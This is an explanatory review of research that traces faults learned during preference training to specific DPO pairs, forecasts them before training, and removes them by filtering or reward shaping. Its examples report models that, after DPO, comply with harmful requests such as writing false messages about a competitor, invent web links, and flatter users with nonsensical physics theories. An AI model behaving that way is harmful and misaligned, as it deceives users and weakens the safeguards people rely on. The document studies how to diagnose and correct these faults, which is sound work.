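Filtering has worked better on preference data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a fault that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing a false message about a competitor in no more than 50 words, but afterwards it often complied. Both versions refused when the request had no word limit.

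To find the cause, the researchers took prompts where the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. They fed both responses to the SFT model and subtracted its average activations for the refusal from those for the compliant response. Averaged over 150 prompts, this gives a direction v for the behaviour. They did the same for each preference pair, subtracting the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity:

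$$\text{score}(x, y_w, y_l) = \cos\bigl(v,\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

Here h is the average activation vector. In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful or explicit, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed the set of 378,000 pairs in three ways and repeated the DPO run each time.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
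|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the 4 worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not make the model worse at mathematics or instruction following, or make it refuse more harmless requests. Swapping the labels slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Swapping probably did more than removal because it reverses a pair's effect instead of only removing it, which is the same reason rewriting does more than deleting. Once the researchers knew which models were responsible, they could make the most effective change without scoring individual pairs.

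Removing pairs ranked by an LLM grader or an adapted version of LESS also reduced harmful responses. Both methods did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed, but worse when 30,000 were removed. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the adapted LESS and $500 with the grader.

*Where do LLM values come from* points out that a ranking alone doesn't explain a behaviour. Some pairs will be at the top of any ranking, whether or not they cause the behaviour. The lowest-ranked pairs in this dataset taught the model to refuse, but the ranking doesn't show why they ranked lowest. It took retraining to show that the top pairs mattered.

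### Predicting the behaviour before training

Attribution of this kind starts from a fault that someone has already noticed. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to forecast such faults from the preference data before DPO. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. For each pair i, let u be 1 if a feature appears only in the chosen response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They sort the pairs into clusters by topic and compute, for each cluster B,

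$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_i]$$

Suppose that for requests disguised as fiction, only the chosen response refuses in 10% of pairs, and only the rejected response refuses in 40%. The average u for these pairs is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. If the average is 0.05 in the rest of the data, Δ is −0.30 − 0.05 = −0.35, and the forecast is that DPO will make the model refuse such requests less. The full method averages u over groups of related features.

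Bhalla and colleagues tested the forecasts by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, Olmo 3's preference dataset. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A version that forecasts changes for particular clusters of prompts had an R² of only 0.58, partly because many clusters contain about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the forecasts may be less accurate for requests unlike the training data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO would change the ranking of Olmo 3's values, with a correlation of 0.741.

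The forecasts turned up faults that few people would test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which describes the same project, lists invented web links in answers on sensitive subjects, flattery of users who have nonsensical physics theories, and a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. It also reports pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, and DPO on Dolci did weaken the model's safeguards. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, but others can check the work because Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, publishes the pairs, intermediate models and training recipes.

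Finding the pairs was easier than removing their effects. Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering with reward shaping, which keeps the data but subtracts a concept's score s from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

On four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made the models refuse harmful requests more often without also refusing harmless ones more often. Filtering can at most remove what the model would learn from the data, but reward shaping can push the model in the opposite direction if λ is large enough.

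For four of the faults tied to particular prompts, the best available method lowered the average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. The fan fiction shows why filtering can fall short. Even after the researchers filtered out the matching preference pairs, DPO made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of the same material in Olmo 3's SFT data. Filtering one stage can't undo what the model learned in an earlier one, and other preference pairs may have strengthened the behaviour again.

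### Narrow sources and diffuse traits

Filtering works best when the behaviour is concrete enough to locate. Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in 5% of the SFT and DPO prompts, then removed individual tokens associated with each trait from the loss. This worked less reliably than other methods for broad traits such as cheerfulness and formality, but not for a habit of mentioning goblins, because that habit depends on a few specific words. Token filtering also brought bold text, tables and emoji back toward their rates before DPO, although filters aimed at one kind of formatting often reduced the others. Rosser and Lee tried to remove bold text that the model may have learned before SFT, which is harder than undoing an increase during DPO.

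Specialist knowledge can also be narrow enough to filter out, since a model can't easily learn a fact that its data never mentions. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered material on biological risks out of pretraining data. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, models trained on the filtered data knew less about it than models trained on unfiltered data. A tone or a political leaning, by contrast, can show in almost any response.

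A developer may be able to tell the two cases apart before retraining. *Where do LLM values come from* found that 1% of a dataset predicted changes in a model's values about as well as all of it. If a small random sample predicts the same change as the full dataset, the cause is probably spread throughout the data, and removing the top 10% will leave most of it in place. Replacing the responses, or changing the teacher that writes them, is then a better choice than a stricter filter.
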